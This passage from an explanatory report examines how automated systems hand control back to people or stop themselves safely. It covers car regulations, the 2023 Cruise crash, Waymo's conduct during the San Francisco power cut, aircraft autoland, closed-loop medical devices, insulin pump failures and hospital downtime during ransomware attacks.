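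The car may still provide some steering support after the handover and reduce it gradually, so that the driver gets used to steering again. It may also weaken or block a driver input that would cause an imminent collision, such as a sudden pull on the wheel towards a car in the next lane. Emergency braking and stability control must stay on throughout.

### What the rules assume about the driver

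Regulation 157 uses the phrase "competent and careful human driver" several times as a standard for the car, which must handle dangers at least as well as such a person would. The main provisions for the human driver require that person to be present, belted, available and attentive, but do not cover how well they can drive. The regulation has no clause on faded skill or on how long it has been since the driver last drove on a motorway by hand.

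One reason for this is that type approval covers vehicles, while countries regulate drivers separately through licences and traffic law. Another is that the regulation requires the car to stop if the driver fails to respond.

The minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop, does not protect against a driver who responds promptly and then drives badly, because taking the wheel and looking at the road switches the system off. A person who has let the car do all the motorway driving for two years may be alert and quick to respond, and still misjudge a gap in heavy traffic. That person might sometimes be safer not responding and letting the car stop itself.

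One general clause requires the car to issue the demand with "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving. An authority could in principle use this clause to ask a manufacturer to show that its timing suits people who are badly out of practice, but the main provisions do not require the authority to do so.

The data recorder logs each activation, transition demand and deactivation, with the date, the time to within a second and the reason. According to a note in the regulation, 2,500 entries correspond to about six months of use. These records might show how long drivers take to respond to a transition demand and whether this changes over the years. They would not show how well the driver steered afterwards. National law determines who may see them.

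### When the driver never stops being responsible

Most cars that steer themselves on motorways are Level 2 cars, whose assistance systems are covered by a separate UN regulation, No. 171. UNECE (2024) states in its introduction that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must constantly watch both the road and the system. UNECE explains that the regulation is meant to allow a wider range of assistance than the older UN rules on steering, so that these systems can do more of the driving while their legal status stays the same.

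Two cars that look alike on the same motorway can therefore give their drivers quite different rights. A driver who is reading when the takeover signal comes is using a Level 3 system as intended, but in a Level 2 car that driver is already neglecting the driving task. The Level 2 driver has no claim to ten more seconds of driving by the system, because legally the driver was driving all along.

Requiring drivers to watch, as Regulation 171 does, should preserve their awareness of the traffic if they comply. It does much less for their manual skill, because the car still does most of the steering and a driver who complies fully can get very little practice.

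### Britain's user-in-charge

Regulation 157 leaves open who is to blame when an automated car breaks the law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this by creating a legal role, the *user-in-charge*, for a person who is in a position to control the car while an authorised automated feature drives it. Prosecutors cannot charge the user-in-charge for the way the car drives during that time. The company behind the system answers for its driving instead. The user still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance, and must be fit to drive.

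This immunity ends when the user takes control, or when the period for responding to a transition demand from the car runs out, even if the user has done nothing. The Act does not set this period in seconds, but it provides for authorisation requirements that the period be long enough for the user to prepare and take over, and that the car deal safely with a user who does not.

Once drivers take over, the ordinary law applies to them again. In Britain, careless driving is judged against the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, with no allowance for lack of practice. A user-in-charge whose skill has faded therefore bears the legal risk of that loss from the moment of the handover. The government plans to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

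### The new UN regulation

Regulation 157 was a first step, written for one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted general rules for automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that identical requirements were put to a vote under two agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in its vote and approved the rules unanimously. Under the 1998 agreement, 13 countries voted in favour, including the United States, China and Canada. Only the 1958 agreement obliges countries to recognise each other's approvals.

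The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the 62 parties on 30 July 2026, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months. That many objections seem unlikely after a unanimous vote, and officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the new rules separate features that need a "fallback user" from those that do not. If a feature needs one, the car must verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If the person is absent or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition. The rules keep the basic sequence of Regulation 157 and extend it well beyond motorway lanes.

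The larger change is in how manufacturers prove that the sequence works. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely less on strict tests with a pass mark and more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. This suits a rule that has to cover many kinds of vehicle, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on what assessors accept as evidence.

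GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a European Commission proposal on how much testing of the fallback response is "sufficient". The Commission would ask manufacturers to explain their choice and number of scenarios, and would drop references to the number of users and to statistical methods for judging sample size. Dropping those references could be a mistake where the response depends on people. If two drivers in 100 are very slow, a manufacturer would have to test about 150 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one slow driver.

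GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes another proposal, which would let a car respond to instructions from "road-safety agents" by transferring control to the fallback user. If these agents include police officers directing traffic by hand, the driver would take over in one of the more confusing situations on the road. A further proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs makes clear that a car must aim to stop in a safe and lawful place whether or not it has a fallback user.

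The text of Regulation 185 may change again. GlobalAutoRegs lists a request to authorise the working group to draft amendments, and the agenda for the group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 includes the provisions on user safety. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but described them as a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology.

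### The Level 3 cars themselves

Few people have ever owned a car that these handover clauses apply to. Honda introduced the first in March 2021, a version of its Legend saloon approved under Japanese law, and made only 100, all for lease. Mercedes-Benz obtained the first approval under Regulation 157 that December and began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in May 2022, on the S-Class and the electric EQS. BMW offered a system for the 7 Series from 2024. Both German systems were initially limited to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h, below the 130 km/h that the regulation allows.

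The market then shrank. Stellantis presented a Level 3 system in February 2025 but did not launch it, citing limited demand. In January 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because too few customers wanted it and it cost too much to make. Such a system costs the buyer thousands of euros but works only on some motorways, in good weather and below a certain speed, so the buyer may rarely be able to look away from the road.

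Mercedes shifted its focus to a more capable Level 2 system that can steer on city streets as well as motorways. It helps drivers on many more journeys, but they must always watch the road.

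## When should the machine be its own fallback?

A driverless vehicle has nobody to hand control back to. Its passengers may be drunk or asleep, or it may be empty. When something breaks, or the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, it has to get itself to a minimal risk condition. Regulation 157 requires a minimum risk manoeuvre only if the driver fails to respond, but a driverless vehicle has no other fallback.

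A vehicle that acts as its own fallback doesn't need an out-of-practice driver to take over. But engineers have to decide in advance what it should do in every kind of trouble, including kinds they haven't thought of.

### What a car needs to stop itself

The car must first detect the fault. It then needs enough working equipment to stop under control, which usually means a second way to brake and steer, a separate power supply, and overlapping sensors. Engineers often add a simpler backup computer that can stop the car but cannot complete the trip.

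Duplicate sensors help only if they do not fail together. Air France flight 447 had three airspeed probes, and ice probably blocked all three within seconds. A low sun can likewise blind two identical cameras at once, so a camera and a radar make a better pair.

The car also needs a rule for choosing where to stop. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, ranked faults by how much driving ability they left. The scheme appears in an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission:

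| State | What still works | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything needed for driving; a minor fault needs attention | Carries on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Driving, with a tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if needed, and returns to base |
| 3 | Enough to pull over | Parks in a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Part of the main driving system; the backup takes over | Slows gradually and steers clear of places such as junctions |
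| 5 | None of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Cars with the most serious faults stop in the most dangerous places, because reaching the hard shoulder requires working steering and a view of the next lane. The ISO (2024) standard on minimal risk manoeuvres begins with the most basic ones, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

### What EU law requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that serve a fixed area or route. It defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle must diagnose its own faults and stop itself if a failure prevents it from driving or it reaches the limits of its operating conditions. When stopping, it should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², the same limit as under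 Regulation 157, and come to rest in the safest place the traffic and road allow. It can move again only once its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone.

The regulation lists possible designs, including falling back to part of the system, switching to a separate one, and using different systems for the same job, but it does not require a second brake or a backup computer. The manufacturer has to explain its choice to the approval authority. If there is a backup, the explanation must cover how the vehicle switches to it and checks that it works, and what the backup cannot do. The authority then simulates faults in individual units to see how the vehicle reacts.

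This flexibility suits vehicles as different as a parking system and a lorry, but much depends on how thoroughly the authority checks them. The regulation does include a rough target of one death per ten million hours of operation. At that rate, 10,000 vehicles each running ten hours a day would cause about four deaths a year.

For vehicles that also have a driver's seat, the regulation allows a switch between automated and manual driving only at a standstill, which rules out handover while the vehicle is moving. The European Commission amended the regulation in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which added detailed rules for automated parking but did not change the stopping requirements.

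### The Cruise crash

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but on 2 October 2023 pulling over made a crash in San Francisco much worse.

A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. She landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. Exponent, the consultancy that analysed the crash for Cruise, calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her only if it had started braking the moment she landed. It started braking half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

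The car stopped within two seconds and stayed still for less than a tenth of a second. Then it drove forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by what the car had hit and where. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have made the car do an emergency stop and stay where it was. But just before the impact, the laser sensors used for this judgement detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software located her at the side of the car. It classed the collision as a less severe side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over into the outermost lane.

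The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. With a correct map, the car might well have stayed where it was even after misjudging the impact.

A different fallback finally stopped the car. Its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault that required an immediate stop. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified or tracked her after the impact.

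The fallback depended on the car's perception when that perception was wrong. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. The EU regulation might not have prevented the same mistake. It requires a vehicle to aim to stop and to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre after a collision, but the clause does not mention checking for a person underneath.

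Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes an update to the collision-detection system that would have kept the car stationary that night. The report does not explain how the new version decides whether to stay or pull over. Staying put after every bump would be simple to program, but it would leave cars standing in fast traffic or across tram tracks.

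California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet two days later. The suspension also concerned how the company had reported the crash. When its staff met regulators the day after the crash, they did not mention the dragging, intending instead to let them see it in a video. Poor internet connections probably kept some of the regulators from seeing it. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

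### Help from a distance

Many driverless fleets include people in the fallback as remote assistants working from an office. An assistant views the car's camera feeds and answers questions such as whether a lane is closed, but the car still drives itself. Because the assistant doesn't steer and the car is often stopped, faded manual skill matters less than it does for a driver taking over at speed.

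The EU regulation bars a "remote intervention operator" from ever driving the vehicle. The operator may tell the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle has proposed. After an emergency stop, the operator may also ask the vehicle to creep to a better place at no more than 6 km/h.

Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, has a similar policy. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote assistants advise the vehicles but do not steer them, and that only a US-based response team could move a stopped vehicle. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 vehicles. About half of them work in the Philippines.

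The Office of Senator Markey (2026) wrote to seven companies and argued that a vehicle with nobody at the wheel needs much stricter remote safeguards than one with a human backup. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that network delays varied between the companies, which appear to be deciding for themselves how much delay is safe. A one-second delay would be dangerous for someone remotely steering a moving car, though it would hardly matter to someone advising a parked one.

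Remote help is also too slow for some emergencies. After the Cruise collision, the car connected to the company's remote assistance centre within seconds, but one assistant saw that it "was already pulling over to the side", according to notes of a later interview.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and can usually cross unaided. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

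This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for them. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

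From the city's perspective, a car that stopped could have done harm even if it eventually drove on. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a stationary Waymo blocked its way. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. The city found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

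Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city had records of at least four. The city concedes that it is hard to separate the trouble the cars caused from what the power cut would have caused anyway.

A car stopped at a junction fits the definition of a minimal risk condition fairly well, since it is stable and unlikely to hit anyone. But the definition concerns crash risk, and the patient waiting for the ambulance faced a different risk. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

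### How a queue gets out of hand

Remote assistance is cheap because cars rarely need help at the same moment. A power cut makes them all need it at once.

Delays can grow quickly once requests exceed what the assistants can handle. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. At 170, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After ten minutes, 300 cars are waiting, which could block traffic across a city, and the next car to ask will wait just over two minutes. In practice the growth slows, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. Confusing scenes also take longer to judge, so the assistants' capacity would probably fall as demand rose.

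Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so staff can react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and lets them cross intersections with fewer requests. The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

These changes deal with the cause of that evening's queue. They would do less in an earthquake that damaged roads and cut phone networks, when many cars might need help and be unable to request it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should demand some proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants compulsory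 emergency plans, tested in joint exercises and scaled to fleet size. Two weeks before the city filed these demands, Waymo told the state regulator that the power cut raised no safety issue for the current rulemaking to address. The city has the better argument, because a fleet's behaviour in a disaster depends on its size, and fleets are growing.

The EU regulation addresses part of the problem by requiring authorities to check what happens when the connection fails or the remote operator is absent. But a test with one vehicle and no operator would not show what happens when 800 vehicles share a few dozen operators.

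### Aircraft cannot pull over

An aircraft has no equivalent of the hard shoulder. Its nearest safe state is on a runway, which may be hours away over an ocean, and something has to fly it there. (Some medical devices have a similar difficulty, because the patient still needs the treatment.)

Emergency automatic landing systems serve as the fallback in some small aircraft. US regulators first certified the best known, Garmin's Autoland, in 2020 on a single-engine Piper. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. The system chooses an airport based on distance, fuel, weather, terrain and runway length. It then flies there, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. Many of these aircraft fly with only one pilot, so if that pilot collapses, the alternative is a passenger who has never flown a plane.

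Autoland's first known use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched itself on, sent radio messages that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely at an airport near Denver. According to the operator, though, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and chose to leave the system on because of the mountains, cloud and icing.

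That is an encouraging start, but there have been too few real emergencies to estimate a failure rate. The system is also designed for an incapacitated pilot in a working aircraft. On flight 447, the pilots were conscious but the airspeed probes had iced over, so a landing system that relied on the same probes would have had no reliable airspeed either.

### One pilot in the cruise

Large airliners have two pilots at the controls, and on long flights extra pilots let them take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit during the cruise while the other sleeps, so airlines could fly long routes with fewer pilots. The sleeping pilot would become a fallback for the one on duty.

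A group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, studied for the European regulator EASA whether one pilot could fly while the other rests. The group reported in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, this could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as two-pilot flying. A lone pilot might become drowsy or fall ill without anyone noticing. Nobody would be there to catch mistakes, and a toilet break would leave the controls unattended. The second pilot, if woken in an emergency, would be groggy for some time.

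The conclusion concerns what can be shown with existing cockpits and does not establish that such flights would be dangerous. Better monitoring of the pilot or more capable automation could change it. Still, flight 447 supports the caution. The captain returned from his rest too late to work out what was happening, and the monitoring pilot, who noticed the missing speeds, would have been resting under the proposal.

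### Who should be the last defence?

The argument for taking people out of the fallback is that they may not be able to take over in time. Someone who is asleep or watching a film can't reliably take control of a car within a few seconds, and someone who hasn't driven for a year may do it badly even with longer. A backup computer doesn't lose ability through disuse. Bainbridge reached the same conclusion about fast failures in industrial plants. The argument holds if a safe state is close by and the machine can identify it and reach it with whatever equipment still works. A slow shuttle on a fixed route meets these conditions much more easily than a robotaxi that has just hit something it can't identify.

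People are most valuable when the designers failed to foresee the problem. A driver who felt a bump would have got out to look, without needing a rule about pedestrians on the ground. In the 13 other airspeed failures that the BEA examined, every crew kept control after the autopilot disconnected. Pilots' unions use this argument to oppose reduced crews. It is persuasive when the person is present, awake and in practice, and has at least a minute or so to think. Airlines can meet those conditions in the cockpit, at some expense, but drivers of Level 3 cars on motorways generally cannot.

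Often the best fallback uses both the machine and a person. The machine handles the first seconds and brings the vehicle to a state that it can hold, and a person then decides what to do next. The King Air pilots had this arrangement, since they could watch the system fly and step in if it went wrong.

How much a human backup adds to the machine's own fallback depends on whether the two fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machine's fallback fails in one emergency out of 100 and the person fails in one out of four. If the failures are unrelated, both fail in one emergency out of 400. If the person also fails in every emergency that defeats the machine, both fail in one out of 100, and the person adds no protection. In San Francisco, the same power cut disrupted the cars and overwhelmed the people who were supposed to help them.

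The combination also needs a rule for when no answer comes. Waymo's cars waited, which was sensible for a few seconds but not for several minutes. A car could instead pull over to the kerb after a set time, provided it can establish that nobody is in the way.

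## How does medicine return to manual care when automation stops?

Medical care has to continue when automation fails, whereas a car in trouble can stop at the side of the road. If a patient's blood pressure depends on a drug and the automation controlling the dose fails, the equipment has to keep delivering the drug until a nurse or doctor takes over. A hospital that loses its computers likewise has to keep caring for the patients already in its beds.

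### Closed-loop devices

A *closed-loop device* measures a patient's state and adjusts treatment by itself. A sensor takes a reading, an algorithm compares it with a target, and a pump, ventilator or heater changes what the patient receives. Such devices can set anaesthetic doses based on the brain's electrical activity, or insulin doses based on glucose readings.

The international standard for developing their controllers is *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), or IEC 60601-1-10, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 2007. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refers manufacturers to it throughout its guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The guidance is not binding, so manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

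The FDA, following the standard, defines a fallback mode as the mode or state that a device enters when it detects a fault and stops closed-loop control. The fallback therefore depends on the device detecting the fault. A device can easily detect that a sensor has fallen off, but it may not detect one that has slipped and still gives plausible readings, in which case the algorithm will keep dosing from false numbers.

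Manufacturers should plan for faults such as noisy or missing readings, a pump that delivers more or less than the algorithm specified, and lost communication between parts of the system. The patient may also respond to treatment in a way the algorithm cannot handle. The FDA wants some warnings before the fallback, for instance when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without bringing the patient to the target.

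Some automatic stops fall outside the standard. IEC's example is equipment that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen drops. The equipment counts as a closed-loop controller only if it also restarts the infusion by itself. If it leaves the infusion off, a person has to decide what to do next.

The FDA does not prescribe one response to a fault, because safe measures differ between patients, settings and ways of working. The device can hold the treatment at some level, reduce it or stop it, and any of these can be dangerous. The table shows why, using plausible choices for four treatments.

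| Treatment | If the device stops it | If it continues without feedback | Plausible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that raises blood pressure | Pressure may collapse within minutes | Pressure may climb too high | Hold the last steady rate |
| Opioid for pain | Pain returns | Breathing may slow or stop | Reduce or stop |
| Anaesthetic during surgery | The patient may wake | Sedation may become too deep | Hold a preset rate, since an anaesthetist is present |
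| Extra oxygen for a newborn | Blood oxygen may fall quickly | Too much oxygen can damage the eyes | Hold a recent level and call a nurse |

In the FDA's example of a fallback, a drug pump whose sensor becomes disconnected alerts the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined level. Engineers call this open-loop operation because the device no longer adjusts the dose to the patient's response. Any fallback should not hinder a user who wants to take over, and its design should account for the user's reaction time and training.

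### What the clinician needs to see

When the automation stops, the nurse who answers the alarm needs details about both the device and the patient. The FDA recommends that the screen show the current mode, the reason for the change, how to fix the problem, the recent vital signs and how much drug the device has given. The fault screen on flight 447 did not show the reason for the change.

The drug history matters because a dose can go on acting long after the patient receives it. For the same reason, when the nurse switches the automation back on, the device should prompt the nurse to enter any treatment given by hand in the meantime. Otherwise the algorithm may fail to account for those doses and give too much. IEC also requires the device to display and log the current target, the controller's output, the measured value and any other patient measurement that the algorithm uses.

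A closed-loop device can also hide a patient's decline. Suppose a pump keeps a patient's blood pressure normal by gradually tripling the dose, so the pressure alarm never sounds. A nurse adjusting the pump by hand would notice the third increase in an hour, but a nurse relying on the automation may learn of the problem only when the pump reaches its limit. The FDA therefore wants the device to display past and present doses, with alarms if necessary. Bainbridge had earlier described the same problem in industrial plants.

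### Complacency and loss of skill

The FDA describes complacency as users checking the technology less often or less carefully because they trust it. It describes skill degradation as users becoming less able to make and carry out decisions that automation consistently handles. Manufacturers should include both in their analysis of what could go wrong.

If safety depends on the user stepping in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this adequately controls the risk. Test participants should have the same training as real users. Simulation is the usual method, but the FDA accepts that it may miss errors that appear only when people use the device at work, so some tests may have to take place in a clinic. The FDA also suggests practice sessions in which trainees experience complacency, failed alarms and rare emergencies.

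This goes further than the UN's car rules on the driver's ability, but it still mainly tests people who have recently learned to use the device. It doesn't show whether a nurse who passes in the first week would still pass after two years of letting the device adjust the drug. The training guidance calls for proof of competence after training but sets no interval for retesting.

A hospital may be able to use existing device logs to check whether its nurses respond to fallbacks more slowly after several years with a device. The FDA recommends that devices log every mode change and clinician intervention, mainly so that investigators can find the cause of a failure. The logs would be less useful for judging whether a nurse chose the right dose, since that depends on the patient.

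### An insulin system loses its sensor

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they need it day and night. An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor worn on the skin with a pump. Most are hybrids, which adjust the background supply of insulin every few minutes, but the user still has to enter the carbohydrates in each meal.

Here is what happens to a user, with invented but realistic settings, when the sensor fails.

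| Stage | What the system does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic dosing | Adjusts the background insulin from sensor readings | Enters meals |
| Sensor signal lost | Alerts the user and changes to a preset rate of 0.8 units an hour | Looks for the cause and tests blood from a finger |
| No working sensor | Keeps to the preset rate | Decides on every meal dose and correction from finger tests |
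| Pump fails as well | Delivers nothing | Injects both background and mealtime insulin |
| New sensor working | Returns to automatic dosing | Enters any insulin injected in the meantime |

The preset rate keeps insulin flowing, but it may not match what the user needs at the time. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 3 mmol/L, and the algorithm had paused insulin because glucose was falling after a run. The preset rate now adds 2.4 units over three hours, enough to lower glucose by about 7 mmol/L and turn a mild low into an emergency. If the user is instead ill and needs 1.6 units an hour, the preset rate falls 2.4 units short over the same period, and glucose rises by a similar amount.

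The preset rate can also go out of date. A teenager may grow a good deal during a year of automatic dosing, and the algorithm will adapt without anyone changing the stored settings. When the sensor fails, the pump then returns to a rate set for a smaller child. Like a manual skill, the preset rate has become less reliable because nobody has used it.

To calculate a meal dose without the sensor, the user has to add the insulin needed for the food to the correction for high glucose, then subtract any insulin still active from the last dose. Say the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate and one unit covers 10 grams, which makes 6 units. The finger test reads 12 mmol/L, the target is 6, and one unit lowers glucose by 3 mmol/L, so the correction adds 2 units. If 1.5 units are still active, the dose is 6.5 units. A user who forgets the subtraction takes 8 units and could end up near 1.5 mmol/L,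 which is dangerously low.

An insulin pump's calculator can work out the dose if the pump still works and its settings are right. If the pump has failed, the user needs to know how to calculate the dose by hand, and also needs to inject long-acting insulin. A pump supplies only fast-acting insulin, so a user whose pump stops can become seriously ill within hours.

Clinicians worry about whether users of closed-loop insulin systems will keep their manual dosing skills. *What Training, Support, and Resourcing Do Health Professionals Need to Support People* reports interviews with staff from a closed-loop trial in newly diagnosed patients. Because the system controlled glucose well, users needed less help between appointments, so staff had fewer chances to reinforce skills such as adjusting background rates and mealtime ratios after a device failure. This is closer to never-skilling than deskilling,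 since people who get the automation soon after diagnosis have had little time to learn manual dosing. The paper recommends structured teaching that includes what to do when the device fails.

In *A qualitative study of clinician attitudes towards closed‐loop systems*, a physician in England similarly worried about users who have to "revert perhaps to older technology or to no technology". The concerns are informed, but neither set of interviews tested how accurately users could work out a dose.

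Leaving automatic mode is routine for most users of automated insulin pumps. In *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (2021), Breton and Kovatchev analysed data from 9,451 users of Tandem's system. The median user spent 94% of the time in automatic mode, which leaves about ten hours a week outside it. The analysis covered only people with at least a year of data, so it excluded those who gave up sooner.

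Users of an earlier system, Medtronic's 670G, left automatic mode much more often. Berget, Messer and colleagues followed 92 young people in *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real-world*, published in 2020. Their use of automatic mode fell from about two-thirds of the time in the first month to about half in the sixth. That was a poor result for the automation, but it must have given them more practice at dosing without it. A system that almost never leaves automatic mode gives its users better control of their glucose but much less reason to remember the dosing arithmetic, in line with Bainbridge's last irony.

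### Paper as the hospital's fallback

In most hospitals in rich countries, staff use computers to order drugs, read test results and record what they have done. The plan for working without them is called a downtime procedure. Hospitals use it during sudden failures and planned upgrades, which typically happen at night.

In a typical procedure, staff open a read-only copy of the patient records on a computer that works without the main system. They print medication lists from it and write new orders on pre-printed paper forms. Someone carries blood samples and results between the ward and the laboratory. A second nurse or a pharmacist checks doses that the software would normally check. When the system returns, staff type the paper records into it.

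The read-only copy starts to go out of date when the main system stops. By the next morning, it is missing any drugs given or allergies discovered overnight. It also needs protection from whatever disabled the main system, because criminals who encrypt the records may also reach a copy on the same network.

Hospital staff do not always follow procedures for working without electronic records. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, published in 2018, Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 reports of safety events at US hospitals and found 76 that explicitly involved downtime. Of these, 37 concerned laboratory orders and results, and 11 concerned medication. In 35 of the 76, staff had not followed a downtime procedure or had none to follow. Only 21 reports indicated that staff had carried one out successfully.

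Those shares don't measure how often downtime procedures fail, because staff rarely file a safety report when everything goes well. Still, the pattern resembles that of the airspeed failures before flight 447, in which crews under pressure often did not use an existing procedure. Many of the downtime reports involved mix-ups over patients' identities or clinical information, which the software normally carries between departments.

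### Staff who never worked on paper

Older doctors and nurses learned to work on paper but may be out of practice, and many younger ones have never done it. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies of cyberattacks from 13 countries. One of these, by Zhao and colleagues, describes junior doctors trained entirely on digital systems who struggled with the change to paper. Younger nurses wrote on Reddit about the distress of working on paper during these periods. They felt that older colleagues understood this distress less because returning to paper was easier for them.

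This is a clear case of never-skilling. Writing on a form is easy, but electronic ordering provides a lot of help that a doctor may not notice. It suggests a standard dose, warns about allergies and rejects an order with no route or frequency. A doctor who has always had these prompts may not know which details a safe order needs, or may recall them only when prompted.

Straw and colleagues give examples of what happens without such support. Staff at some hospitals had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. If a patient's allergy wasn't recorded at admission, ward staff were unlikely to discover it later. Laboratory staff saw more specimens with the wrong name or case number. In intensive care, where computers often calculate doses and follow trends, the risk of drug errors rises when staff have to do this work themselves.

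The evidence for a generation gap consists of such descriptions. As far as the review reports, none of its studies timed junior and senior doctors on the same paper task or counted their errors. Hospitals could run such an experiment cheaply during a planned upgrade, and it would help them decide whom to train and whether an experienced nurse should join each shift during an outage.

### Patients during ransomware attacks

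Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. It causes the longest and most widespread downtime that most hospitals will face. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that 163 of 4,531 US hospitals, or just under 4%, had an attack between 2016 and 2021.

The best evidence on how this affects patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), which links a database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. An earlier manuscript with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes the design. Larger urban hospitals were more likely to be attacked, but no hospital characteristic consistently predicted when. The researchers could therefore treat the timing as close to random and compare hospitals under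 attack with others that were still working normally. According to the published paper's supplemental appendix, the comparison group for the results on patient volume and revenue was hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospitals' patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%. If three in 100 such patients would normally die, about four in 100 would die during an attack.

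This result is fairly convincing because it covers patients who were already in the hospital. Attacked hospitals turn ambulances away, so the patients who arrive during an attack may be sicker or healthier than usual, but that cannot explain a rise in deaths among people admitted before anyone knew about the attack. Straw and colleagues report that the effect was larger in intensive care and among patients with several chronic conditions. They also cite the researchers' estimate that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. Deaths among patients with other insurance would add to that number.

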